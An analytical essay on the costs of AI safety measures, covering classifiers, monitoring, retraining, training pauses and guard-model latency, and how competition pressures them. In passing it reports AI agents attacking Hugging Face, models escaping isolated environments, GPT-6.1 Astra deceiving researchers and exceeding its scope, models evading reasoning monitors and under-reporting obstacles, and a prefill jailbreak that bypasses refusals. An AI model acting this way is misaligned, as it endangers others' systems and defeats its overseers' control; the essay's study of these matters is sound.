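Refusals can also drive customers away. The Batch's *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack* reports that after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, closed models failed to help the company defend itself, and it turned to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model. The newsletter's writer says his own team had a similar experience when Claude Fable 5's safeguards flagged a request for a security scan. Classifiers with lower per-query costs would not have helped either customer, because the problem was what the safeguards blocked.

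Strictly enforcing terms of service could cost a company much more in lost revenue than in computing. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports Anthropic's estimate that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking those terms. That is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion of its $33 billion in revenue over nine months. Some of those customers would have complied if challenged, and many probably broke rules unrelated to dangerous content. Others were probably rival labs training their own models on Claude's answers, which Anthropic has its own reasons to block. Still, the potential loss of revenue gives a company a reason not to search too hard for violations.

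### The tax as models become more capable

The size of the overhead today may matter less than how it will change. In *Safety tax functions*, Cotton-Barratt (2024) treats the safety tax as varying with a technology's capability. At each level of capability, the tax is the sufficient investment in safety divided by the investment in capability.

Some problems need to be solved only once. After builders learned to use fire-resistant materials, they could keep using them in much larger buildings, so the tax falls towards zero as the technology grows. Other problems are ongoing. In computer security, each advance opens new ways to attack, and defenders must keep spending. Most technologies fall between these extremes. Error-correcting codes solved the problem of noisy signals, but they use a little extra capacity on every transmission, much as a probe adds a little computation to every query.

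Cotton-Barratt expects the required tax to start low, because weak systems do little harm, rise to a peak while people are still working out how to make the technology safe, and then settle at a long-run level. He thinks the height of the peak matters most for whether rivals can keep paying. If the tax never exceeds 0.1%, they should manage fairly easily, but if safety ever needs a thousand times the spending on capability, they would need very serious coordination. The next most important factors are how suddenly the peak arrives, how long it lasts, and the long-run level, by which time competition has had years to act on any remaining cost. His guess, which he planned to defend in a follow-up post, *AI safety tax dynamics*, is that the peak for AI comes when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent, meaning somewhat beyond human ability. If so, the tax would be highest when a lead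 over rivals is probably worth the most.

The record so far partly fits this pattern. Anthropic's overhead for weapons classifiers fell from 23.7% to about 1% in roughly a year, a sign that engineers were getting the problem under control. More capable agents then created a new problem, and OpenAI began monitoring them with an overhead of roughly 20% on the work it covers. The overhead of guarding against a known danger has fallen, but the number of dangers has grown, and competitive pressure applies to the total overhead.

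Cotton-Barratt also points out that safety is a matter of degree. The level of risk depends on how much a developer spends on safety, so competition can do damage without removing a safeguard entirely. It can push a developer to review a smaller sample of transcripts or to raise the threshold at which a classifier intervenes, and customers would not know.

### Safety work that pays for itself

*The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024) challenges the idea that safety must be a burden. It cites RLHF, which made models less toxic and much more useful, so every leading lab had to adopt it to compete. If researchers find more methods like this, competition will spread them. The post describes this argument as speculative and says RLHF is unlikely to remain adequate as models improve.

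Its other main example is weaker. It credits the safety gains of OpenAI's o1 model, which did about four times better on a hard jailbreak test, to rewarding each step of the model's reasoning. A commenter replied that OpenAI has neither confirmed nor denied in its public documents that it trained o1 that way.

Another commenter granted that RLHF might cost less than nothing to create, but thought its "runtime cost seems like it's guaranteed to be a positive tax", since customers complain when a model refuses. A third objected that if 90% of safety methods paid for themselves, the other 10% would still be a tax. The third commenter's argument seems stronger. Companies will adopt profitable methods regardless of safety arguments, so the dispute is about the unprofitable ones. Protection against catastrophe is the hardest to sell because no customer has yet suffered one.

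The second commenter's point holds for computing, but run-time safeguards can earn money in other ways. Anthropic's classifiers let it release Fable 5 earlier, by weeks or months, and one of them guards against rivals copying the model. The company is fairly unlikely to cut these safeguards, because doing so would also hurt it.

### What the companies did

The clearest evidence that competition can lead a developer to drop a costly commitment comes from Anthropic. On February 24, 2026, it published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it requires as its models become more capable. Earlier versions committed it to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay on the change, describes how version 3.0 replaced this commitment with a roadmap of nonbinding goals and regular risk reports, and turned some safeguards into recommendations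 for the whole industry. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while "competitors are blazing ahead". According to the newsletter Memorandum, Anthropic would now consider a pause only if it was at the frontier and the risk of catastrophe was material, so it would not consider one if it had fallen behind.

Pausing costs far more than running a classifier, though, and Anthropic released new probes for cyber misuse in the same month. The change shows that Anthropic would not give up its competitive position for safety, at least alone, but not that it would drop a 1% safeguard to save money. The new policy may soon be tested, since Anthropic warned in its amended filing that it could "imminently" meet the policy's definition of research dramatically accelerated by AI.

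OpenAI is the main counterexample. It accepted the cost of monitoring even though it expected to burn $25 billion in cash in 2026. The Next Web reports that a spokesperson told The Register the company would not pass the cost on to customers. OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks just after Anthropic said it saw no need to slow down.

The promise is a weaker counterexample than it looks, because it covered internal research and the sceptical argument is mainly about costs that grow with sales. It leaves open who pays for monitoring customers' own use of GPT-6 Astra. If that monitoring added 6.7% to the whole serving bill, as in the earlier illustration, a 33% margin would fall by about 4.5 percentage points. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety group, thought OpenAI's effort was genuine but said that how long it lasted would depend partly on market pressure.

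Competition can also reduce safety spending that customers don't see. In 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured to its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future, more capable models. Fortune (2024) reported from several sources that the team never received close to that much, and that managers routinely turned down its requests for more. Safety research competes for chips with work on the next model, which usually has more powerful supporters inside the company. According to The State of AI, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in 2026, described the safety work there as sincere but hard to protect when competitors are advancing.

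### A rule that binds every competitor

Leike warned that companies in competitive markets can't afford large alignment taxes "if there is no enforcement of universal alignment standards". Enforcing such standards would mean that a developer no longer loses customers by complying.

*Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* summarises a formal model, co-written with Robert Trager and Nicholas Emery-Xu, in which rivals divide their spending between safety, which lowers the chance of a disaster, and performance, which determines how well they compete. A simpler example with invented numbers shows why rivals can end up with too little safety. Suppose a safeguard costs each of two developers $50 million a year, and a developer that adopts it alone loses another $100 million of business to its rival. Suppose also that a disaster involving either model would hurt both companies, so each safeguard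 cuts each company's expected losses by $60 million.

| | Rival adopts | Rival does not adopt |
|---|---|---|
| Developer adopts | +$70 million | −$90 million |
| Developer does not adopt | +$160 million | 0 |

The figures are the first developer's gains. Whatever the rival does, the developer makes more money without the safeguard. The rival faces the same choice, so neither adopts it and both gain nothing. A rule requiring the safeguard leaves each $70 million better off. If the safeguard cost $3 million and drove away only $5 million of business, each developer would adopt it without a rule, because it would save $60 million. The case for a rule is therefore strongest for expensive safeguards and weakens as overhead falls.

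A common rule affects developers unequally. Requiring a fixed amount of safety training favours large developers, who spread *F* over more queries. Requiring a run-time check costs small and large developers about the same per query, but it is a greater burden on those that sell cheap models.

The rule also has to cover the competitors that customers would switch to. If it covered American companies but not DeepSeek, or developers but not the firms that host open models, a customer like Lindy could still leave, and the covered companies would have a good argument for repeal. The rule is also harder to enforce for run-time safeguards than for training. An inspector can test a released model's refusals from outside, but if a company reduced the share of transcripts it reviews, only somebody with access to its systems would find out.

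The voluntary commitments of September 2026 go some way towards that kind of access. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to pace its progress and committed his company to hosting embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside the lab. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's filing that the company will host evaluators whether or not other labs do, but won't slow down unless the whole industry does. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he also thought the company was downplaying its willingness to accept real costs for safety, which may partly be because a prospectus is written for investors.

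Having evaluators on site does not oblige a company to run any particular safeguard, cover any share of its traffic or delay a release. Anthropic's legal form does not create these obligations either. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that, as a public benefit corporation, the company must balance its shareholders' financial interests against its stated mission and the interests of the people it affects. This gives the directors room to pay for a safeguard that lowers profits, but it does not require them to spend any set amount, and it does not bind rivals. On-site evaluators could still be useful under a later rule, because a regulator would need someone in a position to notice when a company cut its monitoring.

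## Whether a training cost is paid only once

Some of the cost of safety training recurs. Competition puts the most pressure on costs that recur with every query, and the case for training depends on safety training not being one of them. However, developers replace their models every few months and put each replacement through safety training again. Safety training can also make a model more expensive to run. Since the summer of 2026, OpenAI has also had to monitor and isolate its training runs, and it has stopped some of them for weeks.

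### How long a model stays in service

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23, 2026, and scheduled its removal from ChatGPT for October 14, according to *وداعًا GPT-5.5.. أوبن إيه آي تحدد موعد إيقاف النموذج وتطالب المستخدمين بالانتقال* (2026), an article on the Arabic-language news site El Balad. Two earlier models stayed in ChatGPT for about as long.

| Model | Release | Removal from ChatGPT | Days between |
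|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | February 13, 2026 | 190 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 11, 2025 | June 12, 2026 | 183 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 23, 2026 | October 14, 2026 (scheduled) | 174 |

The release dates of the first two come from OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card*. The removal dates come from OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* and from Tech Dev Notes' *ChatGPT Web* (2026), a log of product changes.

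These periods are only a rough guide to *Q*. A model can keep answering queries after it leaves ChatGPT. For example, Business Today's *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex* notes that developers can still use GPT-5.5 through the API. But traffic probably starts to move as soon as a better model appears, and GPT-5.2 stayed in ChatGPT for 50 days after the release of GPT-5.5. Other AI developers may keep their models in service for longer.

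A life of 174 days is short enough to change the result for a medium-sized product. If a model with the invented $5 million of safety training answers 10 million one-cent queries a day, it answers 1.74 billion queries in 174 days, and the training costs 0.287 cents per query. A safeguard with the 23.7% overhead of Anthropic's 2025 classifiers would cost 0.237 cents per query. At this traffic, the training would take 211 days to break even, five weeks longer than the model's life. If the model were replaced after 87 days, *Q* would halve and the training would cost 0.575 cents per query, while the safeguard would still cost 0.237.

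For ChatGPT, the effect is much smaller. At three billion messages a day, the same $5 million of training adds about a thousandth of a cent per message over 174 days, and about two thousandths over 87. Both are well below the hundredth of a cent that a 1% safeguard would add. But safety training at a company of that size may cost far more. Training is cheaper than a 1% safeguard over 174 days only if it costs less than $52 million. That limit falls to $26 million if the model lasts half as long, and to about $10 million if five models share the traffic equally for the full 174 days.

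### What the next model inherits

Defenders of training can argue that making a second model safe costs less than making the first one safe. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike attributes the fall in preparation time from nine months to three largely to reusing data and code. Prompts, human comparisons and software remain useful when the model changes. OpenAI described its safety approach for GPT-5.2 as "largely the same" as for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, which suggests that minor updates can reuse much of the earlier safety work.

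To allow for this, split *F* into two parts. Let *F₀* be the cost of work that later models reuse, and *R* the cost that the developer pays again for each model. If *M* models share the reusable work, each one's share of the bill is

*F₀*/*M* + *R*.

Suppose $4 million of the $5 million pays for work that five models share. The cost per model is then $1.8 million instead of $5 million. For the product with 10 million queries a day, that is about 0.1 cents per query over 174 days, which is less than half the cost of the 23.7% safeguard but still ten times the cost of the 1% one.

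The four-to-one split is invented, and the real one is hard to estimate from outside. The repeated part includes at least the tests and the training runs, since each run adjusts the weights of one particular model. OpenAI publishes its test results in documents called system cards, and it issued four in 75 days. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out on September 3, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) on October 7, the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), about GPT-6.1 Terra, on October 26, and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17.

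The first three cards all cover jailbreaks, safety for users under 18, simulated conversations about mental health, and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. They also cover whether the model accepts the decisions of an automatic reviewer that can block its actions. The safety and alignment tests in the Astra card fill more than 60 pages before the assessment of dangerous capabilities begins. Many of the tests are probably automated, so repeating them should cost much less than designing them, but developers have to engage outside evaluators again each time.

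The results of safety training don't always carry over to newer models either. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's statement that it adjusted how readily both models refuse high-risk requests "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance". Both models scored about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. These changes appeared within a single generation, eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz thinks that even equal scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because the newer Astra shows more signs of recognising when it is being tested, which makes its good behaviour in tests less informative.

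Newer models also bring new safety work. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of disguised requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI credits new training techniques, which took additional development. It also built a test, based on the Hugging Face attack, that gives a model a very hard hacking exercise and a chance to cheat by breaking into the surrounding infrastructure. Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI could not have reused this test from an earlier model, because the attack took place in July 2026.

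Leike expected something like this, warning that at some point the same techniques would stop working on more capable models, particularly once people struggle to judge the models' answers. He described two possible futures for alignment research done by AI systems. In one, each generation needs a fixed amount of new work. In the other, researchers find a solution that works at any scale, so the work has to be done only once.

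The first future, in which each new model needs some new alignment work, may still be affordable. If that work would cost 1% of the model's development cost, and using aligned AI systems to do it adds a 1,000% performance tax, the total is 11% of the development cost. Leike's condition is that the performance tax doesn't grow much between generations, because each generation's aligned systems would do the work for the next and the taxes would compound. OpenAI's record in 2026 looks more like this first future, since it reuses some work but needs some new work for each major model.

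Run-time safeguards also have repeated costs, such as training a new probe for each model. A classifier that reads text doesn't depend on the main model's weights, so it should carry over to a new model more easily, though new abilities may require new rules.

### Training that raises the serving cost

Safety training can also leave the developer with a cost on every query. After deliberative alignment, for example, the model still writes out reasoning about the safety policy when a request calls for it. OpenAI charges customers $10 per million output tokens for GPT-6.2 Sol and $40 for GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models it released in November 2026, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026).

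A 1% safeguard adds a hundredth of a cent to a one-cent query. That is the list price of ten extra tokens from Sol or two and a half from Astra. The developer's own cost is lower. If serving takes 15% of the price, as it did at Anthropic in early 2026, a hundredth of a cent covers about 67 tokens from Sol or 17 from Astra. Even then, one extra sentence of reasoning per answer from Astra could cost more than the safeguard.

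The added cost per query depends heavily on how often the model reasons about safety. If Sol writes 300 tokens of safety reasoning, but only on the 2% of queries that touch on a sensitive subject, the average is six tokens per query, or 0.006 cents at list price. If it did so on every query, the cost would be 0.3 cents per query, more than the 23.7% safeguard would add to a one-cent query. A well-trained model would work like a cascade, adding little cost to ordinary requests.

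Comparisons between successive models don't reliably show the size of this effect. InfoCity reports that GPT-6.2 Astra wrote 22% fewer tokens and scored 6.2% higher on GDPval v2, a test of professional work, presumably compared with GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra used far fewer tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of exploiting software flaws. If safety reasoning had made answers 5% longer, other improvements would have hidden the increase. Safety training can also shorten answers, since a refusal takes only a sentence or two, although a user who is refused may rephrase the request and send it again.

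### The monitorability tax

A developer may also accept a higher serving cost so that a monitor can follow the model's reasoning. OpenAI's researchers found that monitoring is generally easier when a model reasons longer before it answers, and that a smaller model that reasons longer can match a larger model that reasons briefly. The developer could therefore deploy the smaller model to get better oversight, but it writes so many more tokens that it uses more computing in total. The researchers call this extra computing the *monitorability tax*.

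OpenAI's prices can illustrate the tax. Astra costs four times as much per token as Sol, so Sol is more expensive if it needs more than four times as many tokens to match Astra's answer. If Astra needed 500 tokens for a problem and Sol needed 3,000, Astra's answer would cost 2 cents and Sol's would cost 3 cents, a tax of 50%. That is about twice the 23.7% tax of the 2025 classifiers and far more than the tax of a 1% safeguard.

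The tax isn't always positive. InfoCity reports that GPT-6.2 Sol came within half a percent of Astra on FrontierCode 2.0, a programming test, at about a fifth of the cost. On work like that, the developer could choose the smaller model for its price alone. But the comparison doesn't measure how easy the two models were to monitor, and Sol might need much longer reasoning to solve harder problems, or be unable to solve them.

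Each extra token also improves safety less if models learn to evade monitors that read their reasoning. According to the system card that Mowshowitz quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra evaded such monitors better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. Monitoring also costs more when the model reasons for longer, because the monitor has more text to process.

### Guarding the training run

Reinforcement learning for agents involves letting the model attempt tasks with real tools, so it can do damage before its safety training is finished. The roughly 20% overhead of OpenAI's monitoring therefore applies to safety training too. If $3 million of a $5 million safety-training budget were spent on these attempts, monitoring would add $600,000 to *F*. Responding to alerts also takes time. When the system raises its most serious kind of alert, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that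 it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, so even a false alarm can interrupt a run.

OpenAI also now applies its main alignment techniques, including better reward models and honesty training, at more stages of reinforcement learning. Its safety training is therefore becoming less like the short final step it was for InstructGPT.

Delays may have been the largest cost. Immediately after the Hugging Face attack in July, OpenAI paused the use of frontier models in research runs that could execute code or reach the internet, then worked through the workloads one at a time. For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the first time the company had paused parts of its development over safety concerns.

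OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run for longer and restarted it on August 28. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on August 18 that a significant number of other workloads involving Astra or cybersecurity were also on hold until they met the new security standard. On September 1, OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs and said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release.

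OpenAI paused a second time in September, after a model in training got limited access to the internet. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models 11 days later, on October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. To test its repairs, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of the isolated research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, escaped and reached the live internet. OpenAI then fixed the flaws.

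NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that OpenAI's frontier training now runs without internet access. It also reports that METR and Redwood Research had found several new vulnerabilities in the company's systems, so the repairs probably continued after the restart.

The two-week pause, the hold on the largest run and the September pause are therefore over. It is less clear what happened to the smaller runs OpenAI was holding back in early September.

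OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model didn't follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks, according to press reports summarised by Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. OpenAI described the problems more mildly. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the model wasn't as good as it wanted at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users about the work it had done.

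GPT-6.1 was due in October but never answered a public query, so the cost of any safety work specific to it could not be spread over public use. OpenAI probably reused much of the work in GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out on November 17.

OpenAI had already decided to monitor Astra-class models in its products when it cancelled GPT-6.1, so it evidently didn't think monitoring could make up for inadequate training. Anthropic, by contrast, launched Fable 5 early by blocking most biology queries. A classifier can block a subject fairly easily, but it is much harder to add a check that makes an agent keep to its instructions on every kind of task. A developer with that problem may have to train the model more and release it later.

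OpenAI hasn't said how much the pauses cost. For comparison, Anthropic spent an estimated average of $460 million every two weeks on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. OpenAI stopped only part of its work and could presumably use many of the chips for something else. But if it wasted a tenth of that amount, the loss would be $46 million, nine times the hypothetical cost of the safety training.

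Only part of this cost is specific to training-time methods. A developer has to contain a model that can break into other companies' servers, no matter how the developer plans to protect customers later. The costs of isolation and monitoring during development therefore apply to both kinds of method and mostly cancel out in the comparison. They still belong in the total cost of safety, and they recur whenever a more capable model needs a stricter environment.

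Some companies may avoid part of the cost by spending earlier. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that its guardrails prevent misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests, so the claim needs better evidence than the company's word.

### The revised bill

These costs change the equation for training-time methods. Besides *F₀* and *R*, it needs a term for the effect of training on serving. Let *u* be the rise in the cost of answering a query that the training causes, as a share of *c*. If the trained model writes shorter answers, or if a smaller trained model can replace a larger one, *u* is negative. For one model, safety then adds

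*F₀*/*M* + *R* + *ucQ*

to the bill, which comes to

*F₀*/(*MQ*) + *R*/*Q* + *uc*

per query. The first term falls as more models share the reusable work. The second falls only with traffic to the current model, and it starts again at each replacement. The third doesn't fall at all. *R* includes the repeated training and testing, and whatever monitoring, containment and delay the safety training itself causes.

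A run-time safeguard adds *ocQ*, so the break-even point from the case for training becomes

*Q\** = (*F₀*/*M* + *R*) / ((*o* − *u*) × *c*).

Any repeated costs of the safeguard itself are subtracted from *R*. The table uses the earlier example, in which safety training costs $1.8 million per model and each query costs one cent.

| Rise in serving cost from training (*u*) | Break-even against a 1% safeguard | Break-even against a 23.7% safeguard |
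|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18 billion queries | 760 million queries |
| 0.5% | 36 billion queries | 780 million queries |
| 1% | never | 790 million queries |

A small rise in serving cost hardly matters when the alternative is an expensive safeguard, but when the safeguard adds only 1% to serving cost, the same rise can double the traffic needed to break even or mean that no amount of traffic is enough. If the safeguard's cost rises in proportion to the length of the exchange, longer reasoning makes the safeguard more expensive too, and a developer that uses both methods pays *F₀*/*M* + *R* + (1 + *u*)(1 + *o*)*cQ*.

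Of these quantities, *u* is the easiest to measure. OpenAI could run a model on the same sample of ordinary traffic before and after deliberative alignment and count the tokens for sensitive and harmless requests separately. Measuring the monitorability tax requires comparing two models of different sizes that reach the same score, and reporting how much computing each used and how often a monitor caught its misbehaviour.

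To measure *R*, the developer would have to report how much staff time, data and computing it reused, and how much it paid for again, for at least two pairs of models. One pair would be a minor update, such as GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, and the other a larger step, such as GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. Measuring *Q* would require the number of queries each model answered until its final removal, including those through the API. For the pauses, it would be useful to know how many chips stood idle and how many moved to other work, which only the company's own records can show.

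## How much delay chat, agents and developer interfaces can bear

The costs discussed so far are for the computing that safety methods use. Safeguards also take time, and sometimes a user or an agent has to wait for them. A developer can't work out the delay from the computing cost, because a check that uses little computing can delay an answer longer than one that uses a lot, which may add no delay at all.

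The 600-token answer in the earlier example takes about 18.5 seconds to complete, but the user can start reading it after half a second. If a small classifier has to judge the finished answer before the user sees any of it, the user waits 18.5 seconds for the first word. The classifier takes only 0.07 seconds and uses very little computing, so nearly all the delay comes from running it at the end. By contrast, METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack cost roughly $300 per transcript, but no customer waited for it because the agents had already finished.

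The delay a check adds depends on when it runs and whether the response or action has to wait for the result. A developer can check a request before the model answers, the text as the model writes it, or an agent's action before it takes effect. Checking a finished conversation or task is too late to prevent harm there, but the developer may still suspend an account or repair a safeguard based on the result.

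Only *blocking* checks, the ones the product waits for, add delay. The same check can run either way. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Uber runs on its customer-facing agents. It blocks twice, checking each request before the agent starts and each response before the customer sees it. Uber also runs it in a "shadow mode", where it checks real traffic without enforcing its decisions, and engineers use the results to correct its rules. Shadow mode uses about as much computing, but nobody needs to wait for it.

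### Checks on a chat

Chat users notice a delay most before the first token, when they have nothing to read. After that, the model usually writes faster than they read. An adult reads about four words a second, or roughly five tokens, so a reader needs a new token about every 0.2 seconds. The model in the example writes one every 0.03 seconds, more than six times as fast. Users probably won't notice a check that slows the stream by a few percent, but they will notice one that adds several seconds at the start.

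Uber's published limit is that at least 90% of calls to its guardrail must finish within 100 milliseconds, and its engineers measured 57 to 61 milliseconds at the 90th percentile. One call on the input and one on the output together add roughly 0.12 seconds to a slow request. The limit doesn't include the time the agent takes to answer.

The guardrail can be fast because it only compares each message with two lists, one describing the agent's purpose and the other describing attacks and off-topic requests. This should keep a ride-booking assistant from giving medical advice, for example. On the team's own benchmark, the guardrail classified 95.9% of messages correctly, compared with 85.7% for a general-purpose model doing the same task. It approved 4.7% of the messages it should have blocked, compared with 25% for the general-purpose model.

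An input check can run at the same time as the model. Running the check first adds its full duration to the time to first token. If the product starts both together and holds back the first token until the verdict arrives, the user waits only as long as the slower of the two takes, so a 0.07-second check adds nothing to a half-second wait. The developer wastes the computing spent on requests that the check blocks, but Anthropic's latest classifiers refuse about 0.05% of traffic, and at that rate the waste would be tiny. Uber doesn't run the two in parallel, and one good reason not to is that an agent might act before the verdict arrives.

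The delay from output checks is harder to hide because they can't start until the model has written the text to be checked. The table applies a 0.07-second check to the 600-token answer in several positions. It assumes that the model keeps writing while the check runs.

| Arrangement | First text appears after | Answer complete after | Text shown before an output check can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
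| No check | 0.5 s | 18.5 s | no output check |
| Input check, then the model | 0.57 s | 18.5 s | no output check |
| Input check and model together | 0.5 s | 18.5 s | no output check |
| Output check on the whole answer | 18.5 s | 18.5 s | none |
| Output check every 25 tokens, text held until cleared | 1.3 s | 18.5 s | none |
| Output check every 25 tokens, text shown at once | 0.5 s | 18.5 s | about 25 tokens, plus two or three written during the check |

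Holding back 25 tokens at a time delays the user by 0.8 seconds only once, because the next 25 tokens are ready about 0.75 seconds after the first 25, and the user needs about five seconds to read each batch. Larger batches give the check more context but make the opening wait longer. With 100 tokens, the first text would appear after about 3.5 seconds.

Whether a developer can show text before checking it depends on the harm. Twenty-five tokens from a long set of instructions for making a weapon are of little use, but the same number can reveal a person's home address, and stopping the answer afterward doesn't undo that. A developer could therefore stream text about weapons while a check runs slightly behind, but hold back text that looks like personal data until it has been checked.

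### A check that takes the same time at any length

A separate guard model takes longer as the answer grows. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, avoid this with a probe.

Their method relies on the marker that opens each assistant turn in a chat. Safety training mostly teaches a model to refuse right after this marker. If an attacker gets the model past that point, for instance by writing the first few words of a harmful answer for it, the model tends to keep answering. Zhang and colleagues found that a 25-token opening of this kind cut the refusal rate on one test set from nearly 100% to below 10%.

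They also found that inserting the marker again in the middle of an answer restores the model's judgement. A simple probe on the model's activations at the inserted marker distinguished harmful from harmless text with more than 99.5% accuracy. A probe on the last ordinary token was consistently less accurate, and in the one model they examined closely, harmful and harmless text became harder to distinguish at that token as the answer grew longer.

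At regular intervals, the server copies the answer in progress, adds the marker to the copy and runs the model for one step. If the probe finds harm, the server stops the answer. Otherwise it discards the copy and the original continues. Because the model has already stored its intermediate results for the earlier text, each check takes about as much computation as writing one more token. Zhang and colleagues measured about 25 milliseconds per check, regardless of the answer's length. A separate guard needed nearly 500 milliseconds to read a 10,000-token answer. It also used 938 megabytes of memory, compared with two or three for the probe's check.

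The difference in delay between a probe and a guard adds up when checks are frequent. At 0.03 seconds per token, a 10,000-token answer takes about 300 seconds to write, and checking it every 25 tokens means 400 checks. If the model stopped to wait for each result, a probe that takes 25 milliseconds per check would add 10 seconds, or about 3%. A guard that rereads the whole answer so far each time would take about 250 milliseconds per check on average and add about 100 seconds, or a third.

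If generation continues during the checks, the probe finishes before the next token, and the guard finishes up to 17 tokens late. The real gap may be smaller, because a guard can store intermediate results between checks, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does.

The probe's speed doesn't seem to reduce protection. On Google's small Gemma 2 model, with a 500-token harmful opening, the probe stopped at least 99.7% of answers on each of four test sets, while the unprotected model refused at most 1.3%. The best separate guard caught at least 95.6%, so its disadvantage is mainly delay. On eight sets of harmless questions, the probe stopped at most 1.8% of answers.

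Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a few harmful tokens may reach the user before the cutoff. For models whose activations can't be accessed, they describe a version without a probe, in which the model writes up to 20 tokens after the inserted marker and the server checks them for a refusal. At 0.03 seconds per token, each check takes up to about 0.6 seconds. This version worked less well on models with weaker safety training.

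### Guards that reason before they judge

Some guards write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), in *Safety Through Reasoning*, trained such guards at NVIDIA from an open model with eight billion weights. Reasoning of unrestricted length, about 300 tokens, increased the delay by 170.7% compared with a guard that gave only a label. Limiting the reasoning to one sentence, about 15 tokens, reduced the increase to 34.9%.

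These percentages probably understate the delay a single user would notice. The guard without reasoning took 0.019 seconds per input, so the one with full reasoning took about 0.05. Writing 300 tokens in 0.05 seconds means nearly 6,000 tokens a second, which is far too fast for one request. These times are almost certainly averages over many requests that the machine processed together.

*A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) describes ARBITER, a guard that argues that a prompt is harmless, argues that it is harmful, and then decides between the two. ARBITER took 0.664 seconds per example, compared with 0.067 seconds without reasoning. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026), which introduces a faster successor called LR-GUARD, reports the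 same 0.664 seconds per input when ARBITER handles 50 inputs at once, but 9.8 seconds when it handles a single input.

A batch of 50 inputs at 0.664 seconds each takes about 33 seconds, so a user whose request is in the batch could wait more than three times as long as one whose request runs alone. But each request uses only about a fifteenth as much machine time. Batching therefore lowers the computing bill but increases the delay, which is another reason to budget for them separately.

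Delays like these are too long for chat. Even if a ten-second guard started when the model did, the user would wait ten seconds for the first word instead of half a second. Researchers spent much of 2026 trying to shorten the wait, and the table shows three results.

| Comparison | With written reasoning | Faster version | Accuracy of the faster version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLaGuard, reasoning in hidden states | 4.4 s | 0.34 s | the same |
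| LR-GUARD, reasoning in hidden states | 9.8 s | 0.51 s, or 0.07 s for the verdict alone | higher in six of nine tests |
| ResponseGuard, no reasoning | about 10 s | 0.07 s | higher on answers, lower on images |

In *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*, Sai, Wen and Chen (2026) built CoLaGuard by training a guard to write its reasoning in words, then replacing the words, one step at a time, with internal states that the guard feeds back into itself. The finished guard takes six such steps before giving its label, using about 13 tokens instead of 289.

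LR-GUARD puts 32 placeholder tokens after the prompt and processes them all in one pass. It can reconstruct the reasoning in words afterwards, in less than three seconds. A developer could act on the verdict after 0.07 seconds and produce the explanation only if a customer appeals. However, the reconstruction resembles what ARBITER would have written, and Islam and colleagues note that even written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its decision.

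In the third row, *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares ResponseGuard, which gives only a label, with a guard that writes about 238 tokens per verdict. The three rows come from tests on different machines and inputs, so only comparisons within a row mean much.

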